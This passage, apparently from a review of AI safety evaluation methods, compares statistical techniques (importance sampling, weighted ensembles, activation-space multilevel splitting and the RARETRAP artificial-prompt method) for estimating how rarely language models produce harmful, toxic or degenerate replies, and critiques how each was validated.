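Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, drawing replies from an altered version of the model as the proposal. Both versions can calculate the probability of any reply, so the importance weights are exact. The method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

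The check is weak for the rarest failures. It compared the estimates with 10,000 direct samples per prompt, which would contain about one harmful reply if the probability were 10⁻⁴. A count of one is compatible with any probability from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison also left out prompts for which direct sampling had found no harmful replies. Much smaller estimates, such as the 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ for one request in its original wording, were not checked this way. They could be far too low if the altered model rarely produces the kinds of harmful reply that the original model would give.

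To predict the risk from new prompts, Angell and colleagues calculate the share F(τ) of evaluated prompts whose failure probability is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is then

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The test randomly divided the 7,725 rewordings into an evaluation set and a deployment set, and the predictions were accurate. But almost every request had rewordings in both sets, much as neighbouring video frames can end up in both training and test data. The result therefore shows that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of known requests, but not whether it works for new requests, which is a harder question. Splitting the data by request would have tested that.

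Liu and colleagues' weighted ensemble method draws every token from the original model. It develops many replies in parallel, each with a weight. At regular intervals it groups the unfinished replies by signs of how they may end, then copies some from sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. The estimated probability of failure is the total weight of the finished replies that count as failures. Like multilevel splitting, the method directs more computation towards rare outcomes. The estimate is unbiased however the replies are grouped, though a poor grouping makes it less precise.

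In one experiment on a small model that writes children's stories, about a million direct samples gave a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ for a toxic story. The weighted ensemble's average over 40 runs was within about 4 per cent of this for one of the best groupings, but estimates from single runs of 14,336 samples had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the probability itself. By Liu and colleagues' measure, the method needed about half as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision. For larger models, they tested more common failures, including one with a probability of 0.25 per cent.

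The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxicity, the true probability of failure for another prompt rose from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The best weighted ensemble estimates reused the samples already drawn and were within about 2 per cent of the new value. Two methods whose proposals were tailored to the old definition, including that of Angell and colleagues, gave estimates about 60 per cent too low, because they had rarely generated the stories that newly counted as failures.

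#### Varying the prompt

Parulekar and Liu estimate how often a model outputs a particular next token when prompts are drawn from a specified distribution. The model always outputs its most probable token, so only the prompts are random. Their method runs a sample of prompts through the model, records the activations (internal numbers) just before the output, and fits a probability distribution to them. It then applies multilevel splitting to that distribution.

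Working with activations avoids a search through an enormous number of possible texts, but the distribution fitted to them may have the wrong tail, and some of the activations it generates may not correspond to any prompt. Importance sampling over prompts often found no failing prompt and returned an estimate of zero, which is badly misleading in a safety test. The probabilities of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ are the lowest in the table, but they come from tiny models and single-token failures.

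The best method also depended on how errors were penalized. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, activation-space splitting did better on two of the three models and about as well on the third. An older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. That method may suit a developer deciding whether to release a model, provided its estimates are not so high that they are useless.

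Eshra and colleagues' method, RARETRAP, needs no access to the tested model's internals. It turns random numbers into artificial prompts using a second model's vocabulary, then uses multilevel splitting to find the prompts that lead to the most extreme replies. The failures studied were excessively long or repetitive replies. From 3,700 queries to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the method estimated a probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ for a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. In four experiments on open-weight models, the average estimates agreed with direct sampling.

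These probabilities apply only to the artificial prompts. When Eshra and colleagues used a different model to write the prompts, some estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated probability of a highly repetitive reply fell from 5 per cent to 0.09 per cent. The provider's safety filter also blocked 73 per cent of the prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that they had little in common with ordinary use. Eshra and colleagues describe the results as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how common the failures are in deployment. A fixed set of artificial prompts can still be useful for comparing models under the same conditions.

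A developer could combine the two kinds of sampling by drawing prompts from real conversations and using importance sampling to estimate the failure probability for each. If many prompts each have a small chance of causing a failure, this could measure a rate far below one in 200,000 with a modest number of conversations. But if only one prompt in ten million can cause the failure, finding it would still take about 30 million prompts, however precisely the developer measured each one, unless the developer knew which prompts were likely to cause it.
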